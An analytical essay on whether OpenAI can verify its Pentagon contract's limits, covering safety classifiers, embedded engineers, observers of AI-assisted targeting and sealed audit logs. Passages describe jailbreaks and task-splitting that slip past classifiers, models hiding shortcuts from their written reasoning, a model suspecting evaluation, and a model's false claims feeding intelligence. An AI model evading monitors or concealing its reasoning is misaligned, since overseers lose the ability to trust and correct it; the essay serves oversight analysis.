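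His argument holds only if the classifier's misses are independent of one another. In that case, if it misses half of all surveillance requests, the chance that 20 in a row get past it is about one in a million. But a user who finds a wording that works can reuse it 20,000 times. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* notes that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported being able to find "universal jailbreaks", prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, for every AI system.

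A user may not need a jailbreak to get the model's help with surveillance. An analyst could ask the model once for a program that matches phone locations to home addresses, which is an ordinary programming task, and then run it on a military database. The classifier would see only one harmless request, and the surveillance would happen on computers that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

Classifiers have more trouble with facts that are not in the text, such as the purpose of a request. Barak gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI agents. A well-behaved agent ordered to audit someone may have no way of knowing that the leadership chose that person for political reasons, while a human employee might learn this from the news. A classifier has the same problem as the agent because it sees only the order.

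A classifier also cannot identify the legal authority for a request just by reading it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, imagined how an unscrupulous Pentagon lawyer might read the March amendment. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of Carson's examples, a query to find out who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on March 2. A classifier could easily learn to recognize that the query concerns a place in the United States. But Carson's imaginary lawyer would argue that searching purchased records is not "surveillance" as intelligence law uses the word, and that a single search is neither "tracking" nor "monitoring". Somebody has to settle that argument before training the classifier, because it determines whether the query counts as a breach.

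The word "intentionally" makes this harder. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that it can make compliance depend on how officials describe a task rather than on the task's effect. Suppose an analyst asks for a foreign smuggler's contacts and the answer includes 300 Americans. Tillipman (2026) warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that without a definition covering such foreseeable by-products, the word "may swallow the prohibition". A classifier could count the Americans in the answer but couldn't determine whether anyone had meant to find them.

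Company staff also can't see what happens to an answer after it leaves the system. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy "requires human control". OpenAI's main protection here is the ban on edge deployment. A drone built to keep working under jamming needs its model on board, so the ban makes it unlikely that OpenAI's model will fly the drone. But the ban doesn't prevent an officer from copying coordinates out of a cloud model's answer and loading them into a weapon that then operates alone. The request reaching the classifier would look the same if a lawyer and two commanders were going to spend a day examining the coordinates.

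Some terms are easier to check. OpenAI knows whether it has built a version for a drone, and if it can see the list of accounts, it would notice a block of new users at the NSA. But the list would not reveal an analyst at a combatant command who ran a search for an NSA colleague and forwarded the result. Nolan reports that legal scholars see a growing overlap between military operations and intelligence work, so excluding certain agencies does not rule out the kind of work they do.

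### Who reads the alerts?

Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day and ten of those requests cross a red line. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every hundred of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alerts a day alongside the nine real ones. (These figures are invented, because nobody has published error rates for OpenAI's classifiers on military work.) Automatically blocking every flagged request would obstruct a lot of legitimate work, so people have to read at least some of the alerts. To tell the real alerts from the false ones, they must find out who the user was and what the task was for.

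OpenAI's published account does not identify who reads the classifier's alerts or who may act on them. Each alert contains the text of a secret request, so the Pentagon has to approve everyone who sees it. If alerts go to Pentagon staff first, OpenAI learns only what they choose to pass on, and its verification is hardly independent. If alerts go to OpenAI's cleared employees, the company depends on access that the Pentagon can withdraw. OpenAI's headquarters might receive only totals, such as 1,009 alerts on Tuesday, which would not show whether there had been any breach.

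Anthropic's experience suggests that a company that builds a classifier may not be able to read its output. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on unnamed sources, wrote in early March that Claude's classified deployment already had both classifiers that could flag requests for later analysis and embedded engineers who could monitor queries. Yet in April Anthropic told an appeals court that it could not operate any classifier around Claude on a partner's platform or read its output. Perhaps the engineers worked on a different deployment, the partner kept the alerts, or the blogger's sources were wrong. Any of these would be a reason to ask OpenAI who receives the alerts from its own classifiers.

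The right to update classifiers is just as unclear. OpenAI says it is allowed to change its classifiers, the software that decides which military requests go through. But the Pentagon had treated Anthropic's updates as a possible means of sabotage, and on a podcast in March Emil Michael worried that a rogue developer could train a model not to follow instructions (Fortune, 2026). Either the Pentagon trusts OpenAI with a power it considered dangerous in Anthropic's hands, or it inspects every update first. If it inspects them, officials would learn what each new classifier is designed to detect before it is put into use.

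### The engineer as an observer

An engineer at a command headquarters could supply much of the information the classifier lacks. After a month in the building, the engineer might know that the Tulsa query came from a team investigating a threat to a nearby base, or that nobody on the team could explain it. The engineer might also notice that officers were using the model for a job nobody had tested it on.

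How much the engineer sees depends on the customer. Besides a clearance, access to American classified information requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know" that particular information for one's work. An engineer repairing a logistics tool has no obvious need to know why a nearby targeting team uses the same model. Officials who refuse to explain may not be hiding anything improper, since the rule exists to keep people from looking at secrets out of curiosity.

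If the engineer does see a breach, describing it to a manager who has no clearance could be a crime. The engineer could tell one of OpenAI's cleared safety researchers if that researcher also has a need to know, and this may be what the company means by keeping the researchers in the loop. But someone then has to tell the executives who can protest or end the contract, and even the fact that a certain command has broken the surveillance clause may be classified. The Israeli employees whom Google planned to clear for Project Nimbus would have faced the same barrier. An engineer who suspects a crime can go to a government inspector general, but an inspector general might not be very interested in a lawful use that breaches only OpenAI's terms.

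The engineers are also assigned to help the military rather than check it. OpenAI describes them as "helping the government", and the contract papers define their task in similar terms. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. An engineer who needs an officer's cooperation every day will find it awkward to report that officer. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* observed that OpenAI had not explained how its experts could oversee an organization with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Most of those people will never touch the classified system, but OpenAI also hasn't published how many engineers it will send.

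OpenAI has a commercial reason not to find breaches. Its prototype contract was worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon can turn to competitors. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told Biddle that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products creates a conflict of interest. A scandal could also hurt the company. Tillipman attributes the March amendment to public backlash, including a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. That pressure worked because the public could read the weak clause, so it can't work on a breach that stays classified.

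On March 3 Altman told OpenAI employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions," according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, a syndicated report based on a person familiar with the meeting. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* quotes him adding that someone might think a strike on Iran good and the operation in Venezuela bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that."

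Taken literally, this does not prevent observation. Accountants audit companies without running them, and an engineer could report that a command had searched for Americans without taking a view on its mission. But such a report would go beyond technical matters, because the engineer would be telling the customer that it had broken its word. OpenAI's engineers presumably know that Michael had already treated one Anthropic executive's question about an operation as a sign of hostility.

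Altman also pledged not to conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). To keep that pledge on a classified network, OpenAI would have to find out that surveillance was happening, then rely on its own reading of the Constitution rather than the Pentagon lawyers'.

There is still a good case for placing engineers there. Much harmful use is likely to come from error rather than bad intent, and officers have good reason to welcome help with errors. An engineer can warn a planning team that the model invents grid references when the attached reports are thin, or notice that a software update has made it overconfident. Unlike a later audit, this advice reaches people who can use it before anything goes wrong. Misuse may also be easier to spot early on, while there are few users and the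 engineers know most of them. Barak reports in his Windows on Theory post that Altman planned to start with the least risky and most familiar work, and Barak wants very extensive testing before anyone uses the models to help select targets.

Transformer, which is scathing about the deal, accepts that embedded engineers arguably give OpenAI more visibility than Anthropic would have had. Barak writes that the contract creates necessary conditions for success, but that it is too soon to know whether they are sufficient. They may well be sufficient for technical advice, but verification would require that the engineers have permission to look beyond their own tasks and a lawful way to report what they found, neither of which is in the published terms.

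### If the safety stack blocks a lawful request

The contract permits all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims full discretion over a safety stack that can refuse requests. Tillipman asks which provision controls when the two conflict, and the published text does not resolve this. For example, the stack might refuse to analyze purchased location data when the Pentagon's lawyers consider the analysis legal.

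On the day of the deal, Altman told employees that if the model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply, according to Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*. The March amendment helps OpenAI defend such refusals, at least for surveillance. If the contract itself forbids deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data, a classifier that blocks such tracking enforces the contract rather than overriding it.

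Outside the areas that the contract names, OpenAI's position is weaker. In a January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints", and Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The blogger thezvi describes a stricter legal theory, under which a company that has agreed to all lawful use may not deliberately build a safety stack that refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. thezvi doesn't vouch for the theory, but it would explain why Anthropic fought so hard over the wording. Altman described OpenAI's safety stack as something the government puts up with. He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the Pentagon willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", and expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

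A lawyer would normally turn to the default rules for federal contracts, but in March Tillipman could not tell whether they applied. DefenseScoop had reported that OpenAI's 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible contract that falls outside the main federal purchasing rules, and the released papers show that the February deal amended that award. If DefenseScoop's report is correct, the parties' rights in a dispute are largely whatever they negotiated, and much of that text is still redacted.

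The September ruling against Anthropic gives OpenAI another reason for caution, because the majority mentioned Claude's refusals. If a supplier's stack blocks a lawful request, a court may count the refusal as evidence of a security risk. The easy response would be to loosen the stack's restrictions before anyone complains.

OpenAI could also have a classifier record doubtful requests without blocking them. This would not limit any lawful use, so the two provisions would not conflict. The officer would get the answer, and a cleared reader could ask about it the next day. The Pentagon would have less reason to resist such a record, but OpenAI would lose the stack's power to prevent misuse, which Tillipman thinks may be the most meaningful protection in the deal. OpenAI would also have to accept that its model might do something forbidden, perhaps many times, before anyone read the alert.

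## How much can an observer learn by watching the system work?

An observer sitting beside the officers who choose targets, with a view of their screens, would still miss much, because the work moves too fast for one person to follow and the cause of a mistake may never appear on a screen. This would be true even if the Pentagon gave the observer permission to look beyond a single task and a lawful way to report a breach, neither of which OpenAI's published terms include.

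### A target every 86 seconds

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times as many as had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Maven puts data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. Image-recognition models label possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes. An officer can select a box and compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the attack and watch the result, all in the same program. A language model, which was Claude when the war began, answers typed questions and searches for patterns across thousands of detections.

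A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That is the rate of output, not the time spent reviewing each target, because many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets before a war starts. In exercises, an Army corps ran its targeting with about 20 people and Maven, and CSIS reports that it matched a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 officers worked on separate targets at that rate, each would have about 29 minutes per target. An observer who can properly follow only one officer at a time would miss 19 of every 20 decisions.

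The pace dropped after the first day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* gives a figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. It also cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, as saying that AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds.

Faster targeting can still be careful. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. If software gathers the data, an analyst could study each target for longer than before and still finish sooner. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, doubts that this is happening. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review a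 target is "exceedingly small". An observer could find out who is right by timing the reviews.

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. In +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants as potential targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) repeats a quote from one Israeli intelligence source: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". The source felt that a human added nothing except a stamp of approval. Lavender at one point identified 37,000 potential targets. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all of them in about five working weeks.

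The Israeli military rejected this account in a reply that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be accurate, because the military was describing what its rules require and the source was describing what happened at one desk during one period of the war. An observer at that desk could have seen whether analysts examined each target independently.

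### How many decisions would an observer have to review?

An observer who can't watch everything can pick some decisions at random and examine those thoroughly. This works poorly when faults are rare.

Suppose officers approve N strikes in a day, of which k are faulty, and the observer reviews n of the N. Let r be the chance that the observer recognizes a fault when looking straight at it. The observer then catches any particular faulty decision with a probability of r × n/N. The chance of catching at least one of them is about

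P = 1 − (1 − r × n/N)ᵏ

If 1,000 decisions contain five faults and an observer recognizes every fault they review (r = 1), reviewing 60 decisions at random gives a 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 percent, chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95 percent takes about 450 reviews. If the observer recognizes only half the faults, 450 reviews give a chance of 1 − 0.775⁵, or about 72 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes about 900 reviews, nearly all the decisions.

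The formula assumes that the observer draws at random from a complete list, that every fault is equally easy to recognize, and that missing one fault doesn't make the observer more likely to miss the next. It also allows for reviewing the same decision twice, which nobody does, but the exact calculation gives the same percentages after rounding.

If a proper review takes an hour, one observer working all 24 hours of the first day of the Iran war could have completed 24 reviews, with an 11 percent chance of finding one of five faults. Completing 450 reviews a day would take 19 observers, each working around the clock. Observers could do the same reviews over several months if someone had saved the material, but the strikes would be over by then.

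Finding one fault in five might be enough to make a commander pause and look for the rest. But it does little to protect the people in a particular building, because a random sample of 60 decisions has only a 6 percent chance of including the decision to strike that building.

A sample is more useful for measuring how often a system errs than for finding the errors. Abraham reported that Israeli intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 percent correct, and that the army then authorized wide use of the system. Several hundred cases are enough to estimate an error rate of 10 percent. But at that rate, about 3,700 of 37,000 selections would be wrong, and the sample would not reveal which ones.

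Knowing where to look helps far more than adding reviewers. If 100 of the 1,000 targets rest on intelligence that nobody has checked for years, and all five faults are among them, a perfect observer who reviews 60 of those 100 has about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The Pentagon seems to have been able to draw up a list of such targets for the Iran war, because its targeting software issued warnings about old intelligence.

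### The school in Minab

The Associated Press (2026) reports that at least one US missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the war. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, while O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base in the same compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

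As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation, so press accounts of them could not be compared with official findings. In March, two officials described preliminary findings that the United States had carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Some later headlines on what Pentagon investigators had "found" about the causes appear to go back to a September investigation by Bloomberg. Bloomberg relied on officials involved in the unreleased review, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

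Press accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date but disagree about whether AI contributed. The officials Bloomberg cited listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery and staffing cuts. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reported that the head of Palantir's UK business said militaries decide how to use such tools. They do, but that doesn't settle whether the software made an old error easier to miss.

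To recognize the mistake in time, an observer would have needed to know how old the intelligence was and whether anything had warned the officers about it. Sources told CNN that the target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that bypassing the alerts directly contributed to the strike. If so, an observer could have noticed the problem without understanding AI.

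But the observer would have had to be where the decision was made. The published accounts don't make clear whether officers dismissed an alert on the school's file or commanders decided in advance to proceed despite all such alerts. If commanders made that decision in another office, someone watching the targeting screens a day later might have seen only officers following orders.

Other evidence was not on those screens. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Officials later reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. Semafor observes that someone who had only the old file, and did not compare satellite photos from different years,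 had little reason to question the target. An observer reading the same file would have had no more reason to question it, so the recognition rate r for this fault would have been close to zero. The observer needed a separate source, such as a recent photograph or a public map.

It is also unclear which images the officers had. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images were seven years old, but images from 2019 would already have shown the fence. Perhaps nobody looked closely, or the target file still relied on an older description.

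AI's role is the hardest part to reconstruct. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. No public account establishes whether a model proposed the school, moved it up a list or played no part. The compound had been in the database for well over ten years, so it could have reached the strike list without a model. An observer might see only a marker on Maven's map and not know whether it came from the old database, an image-recognition model or Claude.

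It is still unclear what the approving officer saw and changed. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CENTCOM restricted the results to a handful of officers, according to Cohen's sources. The sources also said that nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told Cohen instead that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage and that the delay came from failures going back years. On either account, even most of the military could not learn what the officer had on the screen.

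### Officers who trust the software

An observer will find overreliance hard to recognize in a single decision, because an officer who agrees with the software out of habit presses the same button as one who agrees after careful thought. Experimenters address this by deliberately giving people wrong advice.

*Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target, with help from software of varying reliability. They decided faster than they did alone when the software was right, but their accuracy fell when it was wrong. With the more reliable software, the drop was larger if the program recommended a decision than if it only organized the information. Maven does both, since it displays the intelligence and ranks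 the weapons for a strike.

An observer can't easily judge how attentive officers are by how often they agree with the software. If a system is right 99 times in 100, attentive and inattentive officers will both agree with it almost every time. Their behavior differs only in the one case where the system is wrong, which the observer may not be there to see and may not recognize.

People can also miss events because the software fails to flag them. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. The gauges were always correct. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. The size of the effect may differ in a command headquarters, where officers are trained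 and errors can kill people.

Reliance on AI advice also seems to depend on experience with AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were somewhat averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but a military that gives new AI tools to hundreds of thousands of people within months will have many users who know only a little about AI.

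In a close call during the Iran war, the US military began preparing to act on a false intelligence report, circulated in the spring, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A human had produced the analysis but relied on false claims from an AI model, according to Walker (2026), *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*. An observer sitting with the planners would have seen officers reading a colleague's report, and could easily have concluded that AI had no part in the decision.

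### What the model's explanation is worth

The observer could ask the model why it proposed a site, or read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. This is much quicker than reading the intelligence, and it can be useful. If the model writes that a building is a barracks because of a 2013 photograph, the observer knows to ask for a newer one.

A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of what caused its answer, because the reasoning is also generated text and need not match the computation. Developers mostly train models to reach good answers, and written reasoning can help with that while still leaving out something that changed the result.

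Researchers can change a model's input to test whether its written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, but newer models still have this problem.

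Google described a more recent case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement and might have recommended the model for more sensitive work. Google cited the episode as a reason not to penalize a model's written reasoning.

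An observer in a headquarters cannot tell from the screen whether the developer of the model in use there made the same mistake. Only the developer's training records would show it.

The observer could instead give the model test cases with known answers, but the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it does at other times. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside tests.

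The figure doesn't prove that the model behaved differently because it suspected a test. It also doesn't measure how often the model would suspect a test during ordinary work. If it did so nearly all the time, the suspicion would not help it tell tests from real operations.

Watching real work avoids part of this problem. The model receives text and data, so it cannot directly detect an observer sitting behind the officer unless someone mentions the observer in the input. The officers know they are being watched, so the observer may see the model's ordinary behavior and the officers' best behavior.

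An observer watching the system work sees only which answer followed which request. Someone could test whether a particular report caused the answer by rerunning the request without it, but officers in the middle of an operation are unlikely to wait for that.

### Skipped steps

An observer can find missing steps more easily than wrong answers. To notice that nobody had checked the age of the target file in the Minab case, an observer would only have needed to know what that check looks like, whereas recognizing that the building was a school required a fact that the file apparently lacked.

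US targeting doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, CENTCOM reviewed targets before the operation, but it remains unclear whether anyone started vetting. A person in the right office could have found out the same day. But because vetting is optional, skipping it would not in itself break the rules, and an observer checking only for breaches might not report it.

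An observer can also time the reviews, note whether officers open the imagery, and count how often they reject a target. None of this proves that a decision was bad. An experienced officer may need only a minute to assess a missile launcher in an empty field. But if the same officer spends a minute on every target, including buildings in the middle of towns, the observer has reason to examine those decisions closely.

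People take more care when they are watched, so an observer's bad findings are stronger evidence than good ones. Officers who skip a check in front of an observer probably skip it at least as often when unobserved. If they perform every check during the visit, the observer learns that they know the procedure and had time for it that day, but not what they do on a busier day.

Sometimes the most useful thing an observer can record is that someone used AI at all. In February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. CENTCOM's chief technology officer had said that machine learning helped to identify targets for that night's strikes. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi's death two years later, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication of AI use in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether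 this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars adds that the hundreds of US civilian harm assessments it has reviewed did not examine the technology used to choose targets. An observer's record of whether AI was used might have settled the question, if the observer had been posted where the software was in use.

Observers should also keep watching after a strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. The first two stages of damage assessment for Minab were complete within a week, and evidence of the outdated intelligence was already emerging. An observer who followed the case could have reported that the third stage had not begun and perhaps asked, while the bombing continued, whether other targets had come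 from equally old files.

CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automated check could catch a discrepancy like the fence in Minab, which people missed for years. But if CNN's sources are right, the officers already had automated warnings and commanders chose to go ahead anyway. An observer could count how many of the new warnings officers investigate and how many they dismiss, and record who authorizes the dismissals.

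## Can records made during operation replace live inspection?

If the software records each warning, the time, and who dismissed it, auditors can count dismissed warnings without sitting in a headquarters. But auditors who read the record months later need some assurance that the military hasn't altered it. Cryptography can provide this with few resources, though it helps much less with events that nobody recorded.

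### Sealing a record without revealing it

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to seal records under a treaty banning autonomous weapons, in order to check that a person ordered each attack. They considered it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, because a remotely controlled drone might need only new software to start firing by itself.

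The operator's console records the data on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A tamper-proof recorder on the console, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design would be public, then computes a hash of the data leading up to the attack. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The recorder stores the hash with the time of the command, and inspectors from a treaty organization collect the hashes on periodic visits. The state keeps the record itself and discloses it only if an inquiry asks about that attack.

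A second glass box, on the weapon, records the shot and receives the console's hash over the radio link. If the weapon fired before the operator gave the command, the command cannot have caused the shot.

Sauer (2013) called this a "first conceptual sketch" in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, and no military appears to have adopted it. A follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014), suggested adding a quota of random checks, so that inspectors would open some records even when nobody had complained.

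The hash does most of the work. Suppose a console produces a short record, R, on March 3: strike 417, 14:06, warehouse 12, model version 8, approved by Major Lind. The console also generates a random value, v, which is 256 bits long, and computes

C = H(v ‖ R)

where H is a standard hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means that the console joins the two pieces of data. The military sends C to the inspectorate the same day and keeps v and R. In November an inquiry asks about the strike. The military hands over v and R, and the inspectors compute the hash themselves. If they get C, the record is the one the military had on March 3. If someone has since changed 14:06 to 14:16, they will get something quite different, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record that produces the same C. If the military refuses to open the record or has lost it, C still shows that the military deposited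 something that day.

Without the random value v, anyone holding C could work out the record by guessing. With 1,000 possible sites, 1,440 minutes in a day, 100 officers and ten model versions, there are 1.44 billion possible records, and a single graphics card can hash that many in a second or two. With v, a guesser would have to test each of those records with 2²⁵⁶ possible values of v, which is too many to try. The console needs a new v for each record because opening a record reveals its v.

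Gubrud and Altmann did not need a random value, since nobody can guess a video. They wrote that a leak of the inspectorate's files would reveal only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each one comes with the time of an attack, so a thief could see when and how often a country had struck. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, proposes combining the hashes for each batch of records. The military could similarly deposit one combined hash a day, which would hide the number of strikes from both a thief and the inspectorate.

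A dishonest military could deposit two hashes for strike 417, one of a record with an approval and one of a record without one, and later reveal whichever record suited it. The inspectorate can prevent this by accepting only one deposit per serial number.

If the military deposits a hash for every strike, the inspectorate will notice when a record goes missing. Chaining gives similar protection with fewer deposits, because each new hash also covers the one before it:

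hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Suppose the inspectorate holds only h₃, which covers the first three strikes. If the military removes the second record, a checker computes H(h₁ ‖ r₃), which doesn't match h₃. Swapping the first two records also produces a hash that doesn't match.

This protection works only if someone outside the military holds h₃. Otherwise, a military that controls the whole log can delete the second strike and recompute every later hash, and the new chain will look valid. Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges that its chain check accepts a log that is empty or stops early.

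Chained logs can do well in tests and still fail to expose tampering by the military that keeps them. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its chain exposed deletion, reordering and three other kinds of tampering in all 500 trials, but the tamperers in that test did not have the secret key that the software used to compute the hashes. A military that runs its own log would normally have the key.

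### Strikes that never reached the log

A perfect chain shows that nobody has changed the log, but not that the log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a simple proof. Suppose the military claims that an officer approved every strike in March, and the log contains 80 strikes, all approved. The claim is true if those were the only strikes, but false if there was another that nobody approved or logged. The log is identical in both cases, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both, and the only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

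The claim that every strike was approved is easier to refute than to prove. If an auditor has a complete list of approvals and finds one real strike that is not on it, the claim is false, no matter how many other records are lost.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on coding agents. They made the software that runs an agent falsify its records, omitting one of the model's replies in 14 runs and inserting an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records still passed the hash-chain check. They then kept a second record, outside that software, of what passed to and from the model. In a separate test on 150 records, comparing the two versions exposed 64 of the 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 clean ones.

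Omissions can also be accidental. Dai and colleagues found that one widely used agent program, run as released, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two programs wrote to the same log at once, the log silently lost about 10 percent of the entries, and with eight programs it lost 31 percent. An auditor who finds a strike missing from a military log should therefore not assume that someone hid it.

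The integrator's application would write the main log of the analyst's request about warehouses near a port. The cloud host could keep the second one by recording the traffic between the application and the model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checking AI data centers, proposes recording traffic with network taps and having auditors draw random samples from records the operator has already committed to. The integrator and the host both work for the Pentagon, but they are separate companies, and both would have to cooperate to hide a request.

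Physical counts give an auditor another way to check that the log is complete. Suppose a unit starts the month with 200 missiles, receives 60 and ends with 150. It has used or lost 110. If the strike log accounts for 104 and an accident report for four, two are unexplained. The unit's own stock figures are weak evidence, but the manufacturer's delivery records and a physical count by inspectors are harder to falsify. Inspectors could not tell from a count whether a missile hit the building recorded in the log, or detect uses of AI that fire nothing, such as surveillance.

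Records of processor time cover those uses, but only roughly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to account for every hour their processors run, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI research. They argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. With the same margin, a military cluster of 1,000 processors could leave about 43,000 processor-hours a month unaccounted for. At ten processor-seconds per request, that is enough for 15 million requests. Records of processor time might therefore expose a secret training run or an enormous surveillance program, but not an unlogged strike.

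### False data and convenient reasons

A hash makes later changes to a record detectable, whether or not the information in it is true. If an enemy has fed a drone false satellite navigation data, the record will contain the wrong coordinates. In the Minab case, a sealed record would have contained the same outdated file, but it would at least have shown what the approving officer had on the screen.

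*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) addresses a similar problem in arms control. It proposes that the American and Russian inventory systems issue a hash whenever someone moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead. Nobody outside can check the entries directly, but each country has strong reasons to keep its inventory accurate, because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and maintaining a fake second database is expensive.

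Military AI records probably vary in accuracy. An army needs to know how many missiles it has left, so its munitions records are likely to be fairly accurate. It has less need for an honest entry in a box marked "reason for approval", because operations will run just as smoothly if officers paste in the same sentence every time. Auditors should give more weight to records that the military relies on for its own work.

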